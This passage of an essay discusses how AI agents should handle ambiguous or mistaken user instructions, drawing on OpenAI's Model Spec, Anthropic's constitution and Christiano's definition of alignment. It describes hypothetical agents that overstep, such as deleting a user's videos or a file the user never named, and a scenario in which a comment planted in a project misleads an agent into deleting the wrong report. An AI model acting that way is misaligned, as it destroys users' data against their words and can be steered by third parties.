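The new version also warns against going too far. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that criticizes two kinds of model. One follows instructions only literally, and so fails in situations its users did not foresee. The other "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and substitutes its own judgment for theirs. For instance, if a user asks a model to send an angry email, the model may point out that they might regret it, but it should not treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as their decision.

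Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using conversations and memories as evidence of people's intentions. By Mowshowitz's account, such context should not override the details of a request, and the model should work it in silently or naturally where possible. An agent can silently apply a remembered preference for metric units, but it should not handle a remembered remark about the 2025 report that way. The rule about details suggests that the agent should not swap the years on its own. Mowshowitz also reports that a model facing an ambiguous request should cover both readings if it can, and should seek clarification or offer a safer alternative when necessary. Covering both readings works well when somebody asks what a word means, but not when somebody asks for a report to be deleted, because the agent should not delete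 both.

Some earlier guidance was more concrete. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 excluded instructions "suspected to be mistaken" from those a model should follow, a lower bar than the clear mistake English courts require. It also told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, to ask questions where appropriate, and to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a file. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention an August update that clarified how models should handle false premises, like the user's belief that load_legacy is unused.

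Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), says that its model Claude should interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally". On long tasks, Claude should avoid delays from waiting for an answer, for example by making its choices clear and reversible. But the constitution says that pausing to confirm is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. The expected-loss comparison leads to the same conclusion.

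The two companies therefore largely agree about mistaken instructions. Both reject purely literal obedience and unlimited interpretation, and both leave the model to judge how freely to interpret a particular instruction. These documents describe the companies' aims, and Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### When the hearer plays Humpty Dumpty

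If a speaker's intentions can override their words, and the hearer has to judge those intentions, the hearer can claim that the speaker meant almost anything. An agent that reads too much into a request gives itself the control over someone else's words that Humpty Dumpty wanted over his own.

An assistant that acts on a user's further aims can end up doing something the user didn't mean. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a log file to free disk space, and the agent instead deletes a folder of old videos because the videos take up more room. This serves the user's aim better than deleting the log file would. But on Grice's account, the user meant only that the agent should delete the log file, and they may have wanted to keep the videos.

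Donnellan's expectation constraint limits what speakers can mean, and we can set a similar limit for hearers. An agent should accept a corrected reading only if the user would recognize it as what they meant when they wrote the instruction and the agent can point to evidence for it in the words or the context. The user who typed "utlis.py" would recognize "utils.py" at once, but the user who wanted the log file deleted would not recognize "delete the videos". "Keep load_legacy" fails the test too. The user may well want to keep the function after learning that the program needs it, but that would be a new decision, which the agent should leave to the user.

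The source of the evidence also matters. OpenAI's 2025 Spec warned that a third party might mislead a model, for example with instructions hidden in a website. An agent is easier to mislead if it needs only slight evidence to substitute a different file for the one the user named. Somebody could plant a comment in the project stating that the 2024 report is the only copy of the company's tax records. The comment contains no instruction, so a rule against following third parties' instructions would not cover it, but it might persuade the agent that the user must have meant the 2025 report.

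### The case for taking instructions literally

An agent that always did exactly what people typed would avoid these dangers. Anthropic, in its announcement of the constitution, accepts that specific rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable". Predictability helps users protect themselves. If an agent deletes only the file the user names, the user can prevent a mistake by checking the name before sending the request. That check doesn't protect a user who typed the right name if the agent sometimes suspects a slip and deletes a different file.

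The expected-loss comparison leaves out this difference because it assigns the same loss of 100 to both wrong deletions. But people can reasonably be angrier when an agent destroys a file they never mentioned than when it destroys the one they named. They also know where to look for the cause when the agent has done what they typed.

Anthropic adds that rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, or when a model follows them too rigidly. Literal compliance does little harm with "utlis.py", because the agent would report that no such file exists. It does more harm with load_legacy, because the agent would break the program even after finding the code that calls the function. It doesn't help with "Clean up the folder", because the instruction doesn't specify what to move, rename or delete.

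Literal compliance therefore works better as a limited rule. An agent should not destroy anything the user has neither named nor clearly described, unless it asks first. This rule would have saved all the files of the programmer at Xerox. It still lets the agent fix the bug in utils.py, but the agent cannot delete the 2025 report just because it suspects that "2024" was a slip.

### Alignment, competence or the user's own fault

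The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018) that an AI system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. This definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. In his example, an assistant goes to buy apples because it thinks its user likes them, but the user prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it is trying to do what the user wants, even though it is wrong about what that is.

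Deleting the wrong report can then be a failure of three different kinds, depending on what the agent could tell and what it did about it:

- The user has insisted on keeping the 2024 report, but the agent overlooks this and deletes it. The evidence was there and the agent used it badly, so this is a failure of competence.
- The agent realizes that "2024" is a slip and deletes the 2024 report anyway, because the user typed that name. It has stopped trying to do what the user wants, so this is a failure of alignment, although it has obeyed the words.
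- Nothing available to the agent suggests a slip. It has failed in neither way, and the mistake is the user's own.

All three would leave the same log entry. A reader would need to know whether the agent had recognized the slip to tell the first two apart.

Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose the agent could have found the user's earlier remark with a quick search but didn't look. Christiano thought that an aligned system would also try to do what the user wants when deciding whether to ask. It would consider how important the decision is to the user, how sure it is of its guess and how annoying the question would be. An agent that skips a quick check before a permanent deletion may have judged these badly, which is a failure of competence. If it skips such checks because it cares more about finishing quickly, it isn't trying hard enough to do what the user wants.

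Users are not always at fault when their intentions can't be recognized. If the shop owner who asked for "the old price list" to be removed was relying on a memory feature that had failed without warning, whoever built the feature is at fault.

OpenAI's 2025 Spec divided these failures differently. It listed misunderstanding the task under "misaligned goals", as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files, and kept "execution errors" for tasks the model had understood. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 version combines the two categories into failures that originate with the model, and he would have preferred to keep them apart. The older classification groups together models that pursued the wrong goal, whatever their motives. That is useful for predicting damage, since a well-meaning agent can delete just as many files as an indifferent one. But it makes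 the right fix harder to choose, because better memory would help an agent that overlooked the user's remark but not one that noticed it and didn't care.

Christiano's definition also goes beyond speaker's meaning, because people want many things they don't mean by a particular request. The user who writes "Delete load_legacy, the unused function" means that the agent should delete the function, but also wants the program to keep working. An aligned agent would care about both, which is why it should tell the user that they conflict, and why it might be tempted to resolve the conflict itself.

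### The five instructions

If a user writes "Fix the bug in utlis.py" and the project has a utils.py but no utlis.py, the agent should fix utils.py and mention the correction. If there is a 2% chance that the user meant a file they forgot to add, and having to undo the edit would be a loss of 5, the expected loss is only 0.1, which is too small to justify asking first. A sentence such as "There is no utlis.py, so I fixed the bug in utils.py" takes almost no time to read and would alert a user who did mean another file.

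If a user types "Delete report_2024.csv" and nothing suggests a slip, the agent should delete the file and name it in its report. If the user has only called the 2025 report out of date, the agent should ask before a permanent deletion but can go ahead with a reversible one. If the user has insisted on keeping the 2024 report, the agent should ask even if the deletion is reversible, because the user has contradicted themselves and a short question prevents the agent from deleting a file that the instruction never mentioned. This holds even though the expected loss from reversibly deleting the 2025 report at once, a 5% chance of losing 5, is smaller than the loss from asking.

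When the instruction is "Add authorization", the agent should usually ask what the user means, because both readings describe sensible work and building the wrong feature wastes a lot of it. On the earlier assumptions, there is a 31% chance that the user wants a password check. If building the wrong feature means a loss of 20, the literal reading has an expected loss of about 6. The question should avoid the word "authorization", since a user who has always misunderstood it will confirm that they want it. The agent could ask, "Should people have to log in, or do you want to limit what they can do once they have?" If the user has already mentioned passwords, the agent can build the login page and add that the usual term is "authentication".

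If a user tells an agent to "delete load_legacy, the unused function" but other code calls it, the agent should leave the function alone, tell the user which code calls it, and ask what they want. The agent has understood the words and found the function, but the apparent reason for deleting it is false. If the user isn't available, the agent can do other work. It should delete the function without asking first only if the request gives a reason that doesn't depend on the function being unused, such as a licence that forbids shipping it.

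An agent told to "clean up the folder" should tidy it in the ordinary sense, keep the invoices, and say what it has moved. It has no evidence of the user's private meaning, so it has no reason to ask about it. Deleting files because of such a vague phrase would be the error in OpenAI's desktop example, even though this user does want some files deleted. If the agent reports "I sorted the files into folders and deleted nothing", the user can discover the misunderstanding and type "delete the invoices".
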